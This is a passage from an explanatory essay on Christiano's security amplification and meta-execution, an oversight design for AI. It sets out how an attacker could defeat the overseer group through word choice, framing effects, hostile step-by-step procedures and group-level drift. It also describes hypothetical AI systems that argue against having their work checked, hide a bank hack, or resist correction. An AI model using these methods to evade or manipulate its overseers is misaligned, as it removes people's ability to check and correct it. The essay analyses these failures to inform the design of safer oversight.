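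The copies still have to write to each other about the idea, and one of them might happen to use the fatal words. Choosing words at random is meant to prevent an attacker from forcing this. Suppose the copies choose each of the three words at random from ten options, including the original. They would then use the exact phrase an average of once in every 1,000 times they expressed the idea. If they expressed it 1,000 times during a long computation, there would be a 63% chance that the phrase came up at least once. Christiano accepts this risk because reliability amplification can deal with an occasional failure. He is concerned with attacks that have a substantial chance of succeeding despite the group's random choices.

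Ordinary speakers use the obvious expression, such as "not playing solitaire" to say that someone isn't playing solitaire. The copies would instead need to deliberately use unnatural wordings all the time, without knowing which natural ones were dangerous.

The defence also works only for rare phrases. If a common phrase like "one more" made the overseer fail, Christiano thinks there would probably be nothing to do, because the overseer would not have been secure enough in the first place. The defence also requires that the wording, not the idea, cause the failure. A faithful paraphrase preserves the idea, so rewording does little to stop an attack that relies on the idea itself.

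Taking every message apart letter by letter would be extremely slow, so Christiano proposes doing it over several rounds of amplification. The group can be more careful when the task is smaller. Its members can read whole sentences when they handle a thousand-word message, and single words when they handle a sentence.

### An argument that convinces when it shouldn't

Christiano's second case is an overseer that judges human arguments fairly well, in that hearing them usually makes its beliefs more accurate. The developers want it to judge arguments from systems much more intelligent than people. Some of these arguments might be convincing for bad reasons, and in the worst case there might be a convincing argument for almost any conclusion.

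Handling individual words carefully doesn't help here, because somebody eventually has to decide whether the argument is good. The group would have to make that decision through pointers too. The copies would work out how to answer "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" instead of reading an argument and consulting their intuition.

Suppose an AI system argues that people should stop checking its work, because the checks are delaying a medical discovery while people die. A copy that reads the whole argument may be moved by the deaths. Another copy might see only that [a] has the form "if [p], we should do [q]", that [b] is [p], and that [x] is "we should do [q]". It can confirm that the step is valid without feeling any pressure. But the premises may still be false, and the persuasive part of this argument is [a]. The group also has to divide the work of judging whether [a]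 is true, perhaps by asking what else would happen if the checks stopped.

Christiano believes people can find procedures for judging arguments that are more accurate than direct intuition and at least slightly more abstract. He considers this a largely empirical question that researchers can answer without waiting for powerful AI. He also thinks meta-execution is much more likely to fail to evaluate arguments at all, so that someone has to read them directly, than to evaluate them and be fooled.

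To explain why abstraction might improve security, he describes what a correct evaluation looks like. If you learn that you will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly, and end up believing its conclusion, you might as well accept the conclusion now. An evaluation therefore seems faulty if a full account of how it went would not persuade you. "I believed it because the speaker frightened me" would not persuade you, but "I believed it because it followed from two things I had checked" would, provided the account is accurate.

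If this kind of review still leaves the overseer convinced of a wrong conclusion, Christiano sees two possible explanations. One step may have been faulty, for example because a copy accepted an inference that only looked sound. Another round of security amplification can examine that step more closely, just as it can divide a sentence into words. The other possibility is that the overseer misjudged the review itself, and thought its steps justified the conclusion when they didn't.

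Under the second possibility, an argument can remain convincing at every level. The overseer is convinced by the argument, by an abstract account of its evaluation, by an account of how that account was evaluated, and so on. Christiano calls this a kind of fixed point because making the review more abstract never changes the verdict.

Such an argument would limit how secure the system can become. Suppose each round of amplification doubles the effort an ordinary attack takes, but finding an argument that survives every level takes 50 times the original effort. After five rounds, the easiest attack takes 32 times the original effort. A sixth round would raise this to 64 times, but the attacker can use the surviving argument instead, so the effort needed stays at 50 times the original however many rounds are added.

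Christiano isn't sure that an argument like this should count as an attack. He thinks a plainly wrong argument could conceivably survive every level, but he has trouble constructing a plausible example. He also thinks that survival strongly suggests the argument is "convincing for endorsed reasons".

Historical beliefs that come close are easy to find, though. A seventeenth-century physician could have approved of bloodletting at every level of review. He believed that illness came from an imbalance of fluids, bloodletting seemed to follow reasonably from that belief, and an account of his reasoning would have satisfied him and his colleagues. Every level relied on the same mistaken theory. In an amplified group, the reviewers are all copies of one overseer, so their agreement is weak evidence that they don't share a mistake.

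Under Christiano's later definition, an argument that persuades the copies to sabotage the user's work is an attack, whether or not they endorse it, because it is a corrupting input. The argument for bloodletting is only a misleading input, because a physician who accepts it is still trying to help. Both could count as attacks under Christiano's looser 2016 standard. Neither definition gives the copies a way to recognise such an argument, since by assumption it passes every check they can carry out.

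### An intuition that nobody can take apart

People sometimes answer a question within twenty seconds and can't say where the answer came from. Meta-execution can break large intuitions into smaller ones, but it may eventually reach questions that people can only answer this way. Most of these answers might be sound, but a few might be badly wrong. Christiano imagines someone who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, freaks out, and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could arrange the problem so that the result depends on such a reaction.

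The group can't examine the inside of the reaction, so Christiano looks for protection in what surrounds it. He suggests that the group:

- ask the question in many versions, with the details changed at random
- examine the question abstractly for reasons to distrust intuition in this case
- treat the reaction as one piece of evidence about the matter
- compare the reactions to a range of similar questions and draw conclusions from the whole set.

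The third measure limits how much a single reaction can change the group's view. Suppose the group thinks the odds are 100 to 1 against some action being extraordinarily important. A copy considers a thought experiment and declares that the action is extraordinarily important. If the group believes this reaction is ten times as likely when the action is that important as when it isn't, the odds fall to 10 to 1 against, and the group still thinks the action is probably not that important.

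Varying the question can remove errors that depend on a particular wording, but not an error in the core intuition, because every version will then produce the same wrong answer. Christiano accepts that this case remains, but replies, as he did about the argument that survives every level, that if all these tests fail to expose a problem, it isn't clear on what grounds anyone would call it a vulnerability.

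That reply is weaker than it looks. The tests rely only on the overseer's own reactions and reasoning, so they can't reveal a fault that affects all of them. Someone with other evidence, such as the results of following the intuition, could have good reason to call the intuition a vulnerability.

All four measures also rely on the copies to report their reactions honestly. A copy that panics about a thought experiment may be wrong, but it is probably still trying to help, and the group can correct for its answer. But if the question makes copies stop cooperating, asking it in fifty versions could corrupt every copy that receives one.

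### Whether the procedure works at all

Christiano thought the largest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work while keeping the system aligned. If it did work, he thought it had a reasonable chance of improving security, but that people would find it hard to tell whether it had.

He proposed two tests that use people in place of AI systems. In the first, a group evaluates arguments or makes decisions abstractly, and the experimenters check whether the group does at least as well as people who read the material directly. In the second, the experimenters choose a simple idea and check whether a person taking part in meta-execution can make decisions without encountering it, even when an adversary designs the inputs. The second test is closer to the security claim because it measures whether an attacker can expose someone to a chosen idea.

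Christiano had spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in dwimmer, a project for automating programming. The experience made him significantly more optimistic about the claims in his essay, though he was unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

In a note he later added to the essay, he wrote that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why. His other writing suggests two possible reasons, although he doesn't connect either to the note.

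The first is the loss of skills that people can't break down, such as translating by ear, which Christiano hoped to make up for by learning from outside sources. In his discussion with Dai, he also accepted that some trial and error is unavoidable. For example, if you can only give inputs to a random circuit of 20 logic gates and observe its outputs, you eventually have to guess how it works and check.

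The second possible reason is that a group may behave badly even though every member behaves well. Suppose one copy asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks what behaviour would best serve those values. Both questions seem innocent, but the second treats the description as final. A system that single-mindedly pursues the values as described may treat the user's later corrections as obstacles, so the copies have accidentally built something that isn't corrigible.

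The first explanation fits the words "on its own" better, because Christiano's remedy there is to combine meta-execution with something else. The second would matter more for security, since keeping attacks away from the copies would not prevent that failure. For that case, Christiano advises asking a different question: given that this is only the group's best guess about the user's values, what should it do? The overseer has to know in advance why this wording is safer, which Christiano expected to require progress on the theory of what makes a system incorrigible.

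## The objection that no input is small enough

Christiano's two questions about the user's values are both short, and an honest overseer may answer them very differently. Those questions differ in meaning, but people also give different answers to questions that mean the same thing.

Suppose a copy of the overseer has to judge a security patch for a program with 20 known holes. It might read that the patch "closes 19 of the 20 holes" or that it "leaves one of the 20 holes open". The facts are identical, but some people would approve the patch after reading the first description and reject it after reading the second. Such a change in answers caused by wording alone is called a framing effect. The order of the options and the emotional tone can also sway an answer. For example, "Will anyone die?" may get a different response from "Will there be fatalities?"

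Limiting an input's size can keep out arguments, because an argument takes up space. But even a short question must be worded somehow, and if it offers two options, one must come first. Whoever chooses the wording and order can exploit a bias in the overseer without arguing for anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a broader doubt about human overseers in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines a system trained to win the approval of people who have below-average intelligence and each work for one day. He expects the system, which is much smarter than they are, to hack them because they "are not secure systems". Christiano's defence against this kind of hacking is to keep inputs short, which Yudkowsky wasn't discussing. The objection from wording is that some manipulation would get past that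 defence.

### How little selection a wording takes

Suppose the copies answer a yes/no question correctly 75% of the time under one wording and 35% of the time under an equivalent one. If a large panel votes, the majority will almost certainly be right under the first wording and wrong under the second. An attacker who can choose between the two wordings therefore decides the verdict.

If people with no bad intentions use the two wordings equally often, an attacker who always uses the harmful one only doubles its frequency, which takes one bit of selection. If those people used the harmful wording just once in 1,000 times, choosing it would take about ten bits. Both amounts are below Christiano's lower figure, the one he feels safe about, which is nearly 27 bits. The attacker also doesn't have to bring up an unusual question, because the group needs an answer to this one anyway.

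Testing wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because people looking for attacks would have no reason to report an honest mistake. A stricter limit wouldn't help much either, because even ten bits allow about 1,000 different inputs, enough for 500 questions with two wordings each.

### Whether a few words can corrupt someone

A copy that rejects a good patch because of how someone described it has been misled, but it is still trying to help. Christiano's estimates concern inputs that would corrupt the copy. He may be right that none of 10⁸ queries would turn a careful person against the user, and his critics may still be right that two of those queries are enough to produce a wrong verdict.

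A philosophy PhD student argued in a 2022 essay that fairly short corrupting inputs probably exist. The essay was about "adversarial questions", which lead a researcher to change goals and stop answering in good faith. The student considered every possible text of 280 characters, the length of a tweet. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense, and people have thought about only a tiny fraction of the ideas in the rest. Since human brains didn't evolve to be secure, the student thought it would be remarkable if people had already found the most powerful inputs. Some strings might even work without expressing any idea, just as flashing lights can trigger an epileptic seizure.

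This argument relies on the number of possible texts. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 280 letters and spaces, so even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ corrupted its reader, at least 10¹⁰⁰ would. At the same rate, a set of 10⁸ inputs would almost certainly contain none. The student also found it very hard to see how six common words could corrupt a thoughtful researcher, and recommended limiting the messages between copies.

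Ordinary manipulation gives another reason to think short inputs are fairly safe from corruption. Cults change people's goals, but they control much of what a member sees and hears for a long time and adjust their methods to the member's reactions. A fresh copy of the judge that reads a few words and then stops gives a manipulator little time or feedback.

Neither reason applies to framing effects, which don't depend on finding one rare string among 10⁴⁰⁰ or on a long relationship with the victim.

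### Seizure lights and attractors

One commenter on the essay thought seizure-inducing lights were a poor model of how a group of copies would fail. The lights and their text equivalents resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning model go wrong. The commenter considered these almost impossible to eliminate but not very important, because they probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary is searching for them.

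The commenter was more interested in attractors, which are states that a system drifts towards from many starting points. If a message departs slightly from an attractor, the next person's ordinary habits bring it back. A pattern of lights that brainwashed people into passing it on would be a terrible attractor, because nothing in human nature would correct people's copying errors. The commenter expected strong attractors to look like ordinary human nature, "just turned up to 11". This impressed the student, who changed their mind significantly.

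Suppose nobody is attacking the group, and each message is only a number, an estimate of how likely a plan is to be safe. Each copy shifts the estimate halfway towards 70% because that sounds reasonable. An initial estimate of 10% becomes 40%, then 55%, then 62.5%. An initial estimate of 98% becomes 84%, then 77%, then 73.5%. After three copies, a plan that the first reader thought was probably dangerous looks almost as safe as one they were nearly sure was safe.

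Limiting the size of messages doesn't prevent this, because each copy has the same habit. But the commenter thought that changes to the system were more likely to remove attractors than to remove adversarial examples. In this case, a rule that copies must pass on numbers unchanged would be enough.

Another participant asked about adversaries outside the group, who could search for a message that looks harmless but causes the group to produce an adversarial question internally. The student replied that the essay assumed no AI-assisted adversary had access to the group. Security amplification can't rely on that assumption, since it is supposed to work against adversaries cleverer than the judges. Such an adversary could also exploit attractors, for instance by submitting dangerous plans to the group in the example above.

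### Whether wrong answers can add up to sabotage

A single corrupted copy can use its own intelligence to sabotage the group. An attacker who relies on misleading inputs has to plan the errors, but may be able to spread them over many copies.

Suppose the group will approve a program with a hidden back door only if it gets 20 separate questions wrong, and the attacker can choose the harmful wording for each. If one copy answers each question and is wrong 65% of the time, all 20 answers will be wrong about once in 5,500 attempts. If a large panel votes on each question instead, nearly every majority will be wrong, so voting makes the attack usually succeed. The group then runs the program, as it might have if a corrupted copy had been in charge.

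No copy in this example reads anything unusual. Christiano's limit applies to what each copy sees, so it doesn't restrict the total selection an attacker can apply across the group. The commenter who discussed the essay's tweet-length limit made the related point that the first 280 characters only have to make the reader ask questions that continue the process, even if they convert nobody.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that a system of aligned parts may not be aligned as a whole. Christiano agrees, but replies that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, and he wants to build the group without them. That answer works better for accidental errors than for the 20 questions, where the pressure comes from a hostile system outside the group.

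The attacker's plan may fail if somebody asks one of the questions again in different words, because misled copies still answer truthfully. Many misleading inputs can therefore have the same effect as one corrupting input, but only if the attacker can predict which checks the group will make.

### A careful overseer

One reply is that Christiano's overseer is a well-briefed researcher, not an average person. Another comment on the 2022 essay added that the overseer would probably be a group of researchers with software and access to outside advice.

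Such people would probably make fewer framing errors. Without any extra input, they could habitually restate each question before answering it, for example by changing "leaves one hole open" to "closes 19". This only works for biases they know about, though. It is easy to brief people about threats because threats are recognizable, but harmful wording can look like ordinary English.

People can also check an intuitive answer by reasoning explicitly, and they often feel confused when the intuition and the reasoning disagree. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want.

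Being careful on average may not protect an overseer from an attacker who can look for the exceptions. If wording could change the overseer's answer to one question in 100, a task of 10,000 questions would contain about 100 such questions.

### Who writes the question

In meta-execution, cooperating copies write most of the questions, so the attacker usually can't choose between the 75% wording and the 35% wording.

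This is the best reply to the one-bit example. If the copies choose between the two wordings at random, the average rate of correct answers is 55%, and a large enough panel will usually reach the right verdict. But if the worse wording gave 20% instead of 35%, the average would be 47.5%, and the majority would usually be wrong. Developers could instead permit only one wording of each question so that attackers had no choice, but the developers would then have to know which wording was better.

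The reply is weaker when a hostile system supplies the material that the questions are about. If the system describes a patch only by saying that one hole remains open, an honest copy may repeat that description in its own message. The system could also exploit wording it didn't write, by choosing to submit a different patch about which the usual question tends to get the wrong answer.

Experiments with a single adviser suggest that control of the content matters. The adviser argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it, so the questions come from someone who wants the truth. Even so, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Michael and colleagues that many errors by human judges arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Those judges could ask further questions, which a copy in meta-execution can do only within a tight limit.

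The same paper reports that judges did better with two advisers arguing for opposing answers than with a single adviser, at least when the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. An opponent has a reason to point out what the first adviser is hiding, so the group might benefit from a second source of material as well as honest authors for its questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* keeps the single adviser but accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. This protects the group only if the limit holds even for claims the adviser has worded to pass the checks.

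### When a wrong answer does lasting damage

Christiano treats many wrong answers as failures of competence. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he expected imperfect imitations of people to "mess up all over the place" and wanted a design in which this doesn't break alignment. In another discussion, Dai imagined an AI system that hacks a bank to make money for its user because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano called this a competence failure too. He thought a system could probably avoid it, and that a system that made a mistake of this size could still improve towards what the user wants.

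A group can recover from scattered mistakes if its members remain honest and the user can still correct them. But an attacker can choose which mistake the group makes, and some mistakes are hard to notice. Yudkowsky describes an AI system that has to write a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. An overseer can run the program and see that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to tell whether the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An honest overseer may wrongly say that it doesn't, and the solved cube wouldn't reveal the error.

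Christiano's answer to this example doesn't depend on short inputs. He wants a smarter overseer to examine how the weaker system arrived at its output, and separate methods for finding situations in which a system is likely to cause harm. He thinks both are hard problems but sees no reason yet to be very pessimistic.

The group could also be more careful about decisions that it can't reverse. In the discussion of Dai's criticism, Christiano argued that it takes little sophistication to notice that a permanent, binding agreement is serious, even if judging it is very difficult. This would help most when a decision is plainly irreversible, so a hostile system would have a reason to make an irreversible decision look routine, for example by calling the permanent deletion of a company's backups "clearing out old files".

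## The objection that dividing inputs moves the danger elsewhere

If it could read the whole plan, a copy asked to approve "clearing out old files" might realise that the files are the company's only backups. Meta-execution deliberately prevents each copy from seeing the whole plan. Several critics have argued that this protects each copy but makes the group less safe, because the danger moves from what the copies read to how their work fits together.

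### Running the attacker's program

In 2018 Christiano offered prizes for criticism of his approach, and eric_langlois won $3,000 for a point about Turing completeness. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. The term comes from the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time, by following a table of rules. In *All of eric_langlois's Comments + Replies*, eric_langlois points out that meta-execution could imitate such a machine by keeping the tape's contents behind one pointer and the current position behind another.

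Each step of the machine is a tiny task. A copy might learn that the machine is in state 3 and is reading a 1, look up the rule for that case, and reply "write 0, move right, go to state 5". The copy has answered correctly after reading only a few symbols, but it doesn't know whether the machine is adding up a column of figures or computing how to empty a bank account.

An attacker still needs a way to make the group do this. Suppose a hostile system submits a financial report with a 500-step procedure for checking the figures in its appendix, and the group decides to follow it. One copy compares two numbers, another moves an item from one list to another, and another looks up step 212. The procedure ends with the verdict the attacker wanted. No copy was corrupted and each answered its own question correctly, so the only mistake was the decision to follow the appendix.

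A framework that can run any program doesn't have to produce groups that run whatever program they receive. eric_langlois accepts this, but suspects that any group able to answer general questions will be Turing complete in practice. Computing systems often become Turing complete by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of examples, warns that this can happen in almost any sufficiently complex system unless its designers carefully prevent it, and that attackers can use this unintended capability against the rest of the system.

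A budget doesn't solve the problem. A limit of 10⁹ operations stops the group from running a program forever, but it is more than enough to run one that picks the wrong answer.

### Honest parts in a hostile order

eric_langlois compares the danger to return-oriented programming, a technique for taking over software. In an older kind of attack, the attacker slips their own code into a computer's memory and tricks the processor into running it. Operating systems can block this by refusing to run anything stored as data.

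Return-oriented programming gets around the block by using only code already in the legitimate program. The attacker looks for short fragments that each do one small thing, such as moving a number, and then jump to the next address on a list in memory. An attacker who can overwrite that list can run the fragments in any order, and so control what the program does even though honest programmers wrote every instruction.

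The fragments originally had to end in a "return" instruction, but *Escape From Return-Oriented Programming* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2010) showed that removing those instructions would not be a sufficient defence. On the common x86 processors, other sequences of instructions behave like a return, and large Linux libraries contain enough of them to build a Turing-complete set. Similarly, telling the copies never to follow a procedure in an appendix might leave many other ways for an input to direct their work.

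The analogy is imperfect because return-oriented programming starts from a bug that lets the attacker overwrite the list of addresses. In meta-execution, nobody can overwrite a message, and the copies decide what to ask next, so the attacker has to induce them to take their next step from the input.

Turing completeness also doesn't determine whether an attacker will succeed. A web browser runs strangers' programs, which can compute anything, but it restricts which files and accounts they can reach. A group of copies could likewise work out what a hostile procedure does without acting on the result. This is safe only if the copies always treat the input as something to examine, never as instructions. That rule is reasonable, but millions of copies have to apply it, and each sees only a line or two.

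Saunders strengthened this objection. If developers accept that the group will be Turing complete and hope that dangerous inputs are difficult to find, restricting what each member sees may make it harder for the group to notice and avoid such an input. An accountant who read the whole appendix might spot that step 212 throws away every unfavourable figure, but the copy that handles step 212 sees only "remove from [x] the items that are also in [y]".

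Christiano described the original comment as an intuition pump for why security amplification may be harder than people expect. That description seems about right, since nobody in the discussion constructed an input that would take over a group or estimated how many bits of selection such an input would need. But the comment does show that keeping every message below the complexity of an attack on one person isn't enough to establish that the group is safe.

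### Knowledge that only works on whole inputs

The accountant spots step 212 partly through experience that would be hard to write down. Wei Dai, whose criticism won the largest prize ($5,000), argued that people can use much of their knowledge only when they see the whole problem.

His example was translation. A fluent translator has absorbed a huge number of sentences and can't inspect what they learned from them. They can only read a new sentence and see what translation comes to mind. A group whose members each see one word can't use this ability. Christiano accepts this loss in *Universality and security amplification*, where he says that after enough rounds the system may contain no knowledge of French and be left with recommendations such as consulting a dictionary.

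Dai suggested that knowing how to be helpful may be the same kind of knowledge. He tried to describe what he does when he wants to help someone and keep them in control. He builds a picture of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. Then he looks for a course of action that balances the request, the person's values and their ability to stay in charge. He couldn't explain how he does most of this, so he couldn't divide it into small questions.

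For example, a user might write "get rid of the Henderson account". An assistant who knew that the user had just argued with a client called Henderson would probably check before doing anything. Copies who separately look up "get rid of" and "account" may delete Henderson's records. Dai expected an overseer built from small pieces to be overly literal in this way, and often to miss a request's second meaning.

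Christiano's remedy for lost abilities is to let the group learn from outside sources, including human experts. Dai raised two problems with this:

- If the copies contribute only literal-minded clerical work, it isn't clear why developers should involve them at all, when they could train an ordinary machine learning system on the same sources.
- The outside expert is a person too. Showing the expert large inputs risks corrupting them, after which the group would learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness. Showing them small inputs leaves out most of what they know.

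Saunders replied that the limit applies only to what the copies read while working. Researchers could spend as long as they liked preparing the overseer beforehand. They could write a manual with a checklist for behaving corrigibly and warnings about how splitting a question might cause it to be misread. They could also search for questions that still caused mistakes.

Dai answered that an overseer who follows such a manual is no longer using human judgment. The copies become "human transistors" that carry out somebody else's algorithm, and if researchers can write the algorithm, they may as well run it on a computer. Christiano gave two reasons to use amplification anyway. The first, which he thought mattered more, was that researchers might find an algorithm that works but is hopelessly slow, and amplification with distillation could produce a fast approximation to it. The second was that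 people answering small questions can express far more than hand-written code can.

Dai pointed out that the speed-up doesn't require a human overseer, and Christiano agreed. This is consistent with his interest in an explicit core for reasoning, but it changes the proposal substantially. Copying a careful person was attractive because the system would inherit that person's good sense. Without a human overseer, the good sense has to come from whoever writes the algorithm.

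Dai's comparison with transistors goes too far, though. A copy that reads "do children find it hard to sit still?" draws on a lifetime of experience that nobody had to write down, and a transistor has no such experience. It is unclear how much of a person's judgment can go into answering questions that short.

### What Dai had misread

Dai later told Christiano that he had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigible. Christiano had written that a corrigible system helps its user make better decisions, clarify their preferences and stay in effective control of their resources, and Dai reasonably took this to require something close to a human ability to understand people.

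Christiano meant only that the system does these things as well as it can. A system that understands its user badly can still be corrigible if it tries to help and doesn't undermine the user's control. Dai's bank-hacking system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, but not if it didn't know the user would object. Christiano finds it more plausible that training can prevent deliberate hiding than honest mistakes, because hiding requires the system to do something hostile, while a mistake requires only that it not know something.

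The correction removes the strongest form of Dai's conclusion, that corrigibility can't be learned safely in small pieces. A person may not need to see a whole request to refuse to deceive whoever made it. Christiano still called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

A narrower objection about competence remains. Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning can't reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped for a core that would get better at this as developers amplified it, without starting to resist correction as it pursued goals. Dai worried that until the group learned to understand its users, it would have to either refuse everything except mechanical tasks or fairly often make mistakes like hacking the bank. He thought most people would not call such a system aligned.

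### How helpful members can form an unhelpful group

Even if every copy keeps trying to help, the group may not. Christiano says that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can be unaligned. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example in which the user wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another takes on that subgoal without understanding its purpose, and achieves it by counting every view three times.

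The failure in this example occurs because the second group doesn't know the purpose of its work, not because anyone is hostile or the task is especially hard. Ordinary organisations make this mistake even when their staff can read anything they like. It may be more common in meta-execution, because the copies deliberately remove context from their messages. They could attach the purpose to every subgoal, but this would make the messages longer, and a purpose that came from a hostile input could carry an attack.

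Christiano's own example is the pair of questions described earlier, in which one copy asks what the user wants and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Saunders wondered whether the second question would be safe if the group had a very good model of the user or pursued the values only mildly. Christiano thought it would not be, and that the second question was the wrong one to ask.

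For example, suppose the group is deciding whether to delete a set of customer records. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the user would like the extra storage space, which would make deletion worth 10 points, and a 10% chance that the user needs the records, which would make it worth −100. Asking the user subtracts 1 point.

| What the group does | How it reasons | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
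| Deletes the records | Treats its best guess as final and expects 10 points | −1 |
| Leaves the records alone | Averages over both possibilities | 0 |
| Asks, then acts on the answer | Remembers that its guess is about a person who can reply | 8 |

Dai had assumed that a description of the user's values would include the group's uncertainty, and that this would be enough to rule out deletion. Christiano replied that the group must also keep track of whose values they are. If a copy receives only "90% this, 10% that", with no mention of the user, it has nobody to ask, and the best it can do is leave the records alone. It also has no particular reason to welcome a correction.

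Christiano suggests that the copies watch for bad steps as they plan. If a copy is working backwards from a goal and arrives at "make sure this meddlesome human can't stop me", it should realise something has gone wrong. A person reading the whole plan would easily recognise that step, but in meta-execution it might appear as "make sure [p] can't do [q] before [r]", which could also describe a lock on a medicine cabinet. The copy has to open the pointers to tell the difference, and the more often copies do so, the more of the input they see. It might help to require copies to open the pointers whenever a step restricts somebody, although an attacker could then use such steps to choose what they read.

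The other group-level danger in Christiano's second essay comes from selection inside the group. If copies keep reusing methods that seem to work, the methods that are good at getting reused will spread, and over a long computation some of them may start to act like agents with their own goals. He thinks developers could probably deal with this by applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups, treating each group as a single member of a larger one. He also says that the tools to analyse the problem don't exist and that he finds it confusing.

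### The price of small pieces

Most of these failures would be easier to prevent if the copies could read more, but reading more exposes them to manipulation. The same trade-off affects how well the system works. Christiano wants an aligned system to be competitive, meaning that it performs about as well as an unaligned one and doesn't cost much more, because otherwise people will be tempted to use the unaligned one.

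He wants the proportional overhead of alignment to fall towards zero as systems become more complex. He would be pessimistic if that proportion stayed constant, even if the overhead only equalled the resources used by the unaligned system, and he would consider the approach doomed if the proportion grew.

The enormous trees of questions in meta-execution don't automatically break this standard, because with distillation developers don't have to run a whole tree. Christiano says the important constraint is that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the original task.

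Dai gave two examples of tasks that might be harder to learn when divided into small steps. Machine learning systems can learn to translate from pairs of sentences. A group that translates through small questions needs explicit knowledge of grammar and meaning, which may be harder for such a system to learn than translation itself. A model might also learn to predict some property of a molecule directly from data. If the group has to break the prediction into steps, those steps might amount to a quantum mechanical simulation, which is much harder to learn than the prediction.

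Christiano answered that the group doesn't have to reason from first principles. If an ordinary system succeeds with a rule nobody understands, the group can use the rule too, provided someone can argue that it is safe. This could restore the performance, but the group would then rely on something it can't break into parts, which dividing the work was meant to avoid.

The group also has trouble learning from its mistakes. If a tree of questions produces a bad translation, somebody has to find out which of a vast number of answers caused it, whereas training a neural network adjusts all the connections that contributed to an error. Saunders proposed starting from the correct translation and asking, at each level, which changes to the smaller answers would have produced it. Dai objected that many different changes might have produced it. Christiano didn't expect to repair trees this way and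 preferred to save the experience in a collection that later copies could consult, because searching for trees that happen to do well would bring back the normal dangers of machine learning.

One critic in the prize discussion concluded that the method can be aligned if it breaks tasks down far enough, or achieve state-of-the-art performance if it doesn't, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular training techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. An AI system that gains an advantage by learning from whole human judgments uses a possibly dangerous source of data, and he treats making that source safe as a separate problem. The critic asked whether this was "cheating", since the comparison lets the aligned system use amplification but doesn't let its competitors use the same method with larger pieces. Christiano's answer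 is a coherent way to define a research problem, but it is less useful to a developer choosing between the two systems, because a rival that reads whole sentences will translate better however the research is divided.

Another commenter worried that, because the version with large pieces looks safe, governments or companies under competitive pressure might adopt it without ever solving the problem of attacks on the overseer. They might consider that problem too esoteric to delay something useful.

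### What became of the idea

Christiano never firmly chose small pieces. In a later discussion about training methods, one participant recalled that Christiano had last put the odds between low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight at about even. Another participant thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, though "it'd be nice if it worked". He or she preferred to filter out strange inputs before they reached the group, and to have the amplified overseer inspect the inside of the model it was training. An overseer that can see how a model arrives at its answers may be able to tell whether the model is trying to trick it, even with no limit on how much anyone reads. Christiano's plan also needed this kind of inspection. He wrote in 2016 that security amplification couldn't replace it, because distillation depends on it.

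Interest in the original proposal then faded. A commenter on Christiano's 2016 essay asked why people rarely talked about security amplification or meta-execution any more. The commenter had found only one passing reference to either phrase in three years on the discussion site LessWrong, and wondered whether researchers no longer thought the problem important, had found it too hard, or had too many other problems to work on. The one person who replied cited no experiment or proof, but said the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

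More recent plans keep the broader aim of amplification. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan still relies on helping human judges assess work they couldn't assess alone, but most of the methods it groups under amplified oversight don't need the judge's inputs to be short. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also breaks the judgment of an answer into a series of checks. Its protection comes from limiting the chance that each check passes a false claim, whereas Christiano wanted to limit what could reach the judge.

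## How far a few words can move human judgment

Christiano's limit on inputs rests on a claim about human psychology, and survey researchers and psychologists have spent decades measuring how people react to small changes in a text. Their experiments mostly concern misleading inputs. Participants read a sentence or two and answer in good faith, and the researchers compare the answers of people who read slightly different versions. Inputs that corrupt people are harder to study, because the participants would first have to be working for somebody and the researchers would then have to send them messages that might make them stop doing so.

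### One changed phrase in a survey

Since 1973, interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked samples of Americans whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a series of problems. Smith (2006) describes experiments with the question's wording, which have run since 1984. That year, interviewers gave each of three versions of the 11-item list to a random third of respondents. Support for spending differed most between "welfare" and two variants, one of which was "assistance for the poor".

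The gap has lasted. According to Truthout's *Why People Love Assistance to the Poor but Hate Welfare*, 58% of white people in 2014 thought the country was spending too much on welfare, but only 16% thought it was spending too much on the poor. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* makes the same comparison with the 2010 General Social Survey, in which separate groups answered the two versions, so respondents couldn't notice the contrast and give matching answers.

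The two versions of the spending question differed only in the few words that named the item. Everyone heard the preamble, which brings the question to about 70 words, far more than the 5 to 17 that fit Christiano's range. "Are we spending too much on welfare?" has seven words, which is within that range.

This comparison isn't quite a pure framing effect, because the two phrases can refer to different things. "Welfare" usually means particular government programmes, whereas "assistance to the poor" could include school meals or help with rent. Someone who thinks the programmes are badly run can say that the country spends too much on welfare and too little on the poor without contradicting themselves.

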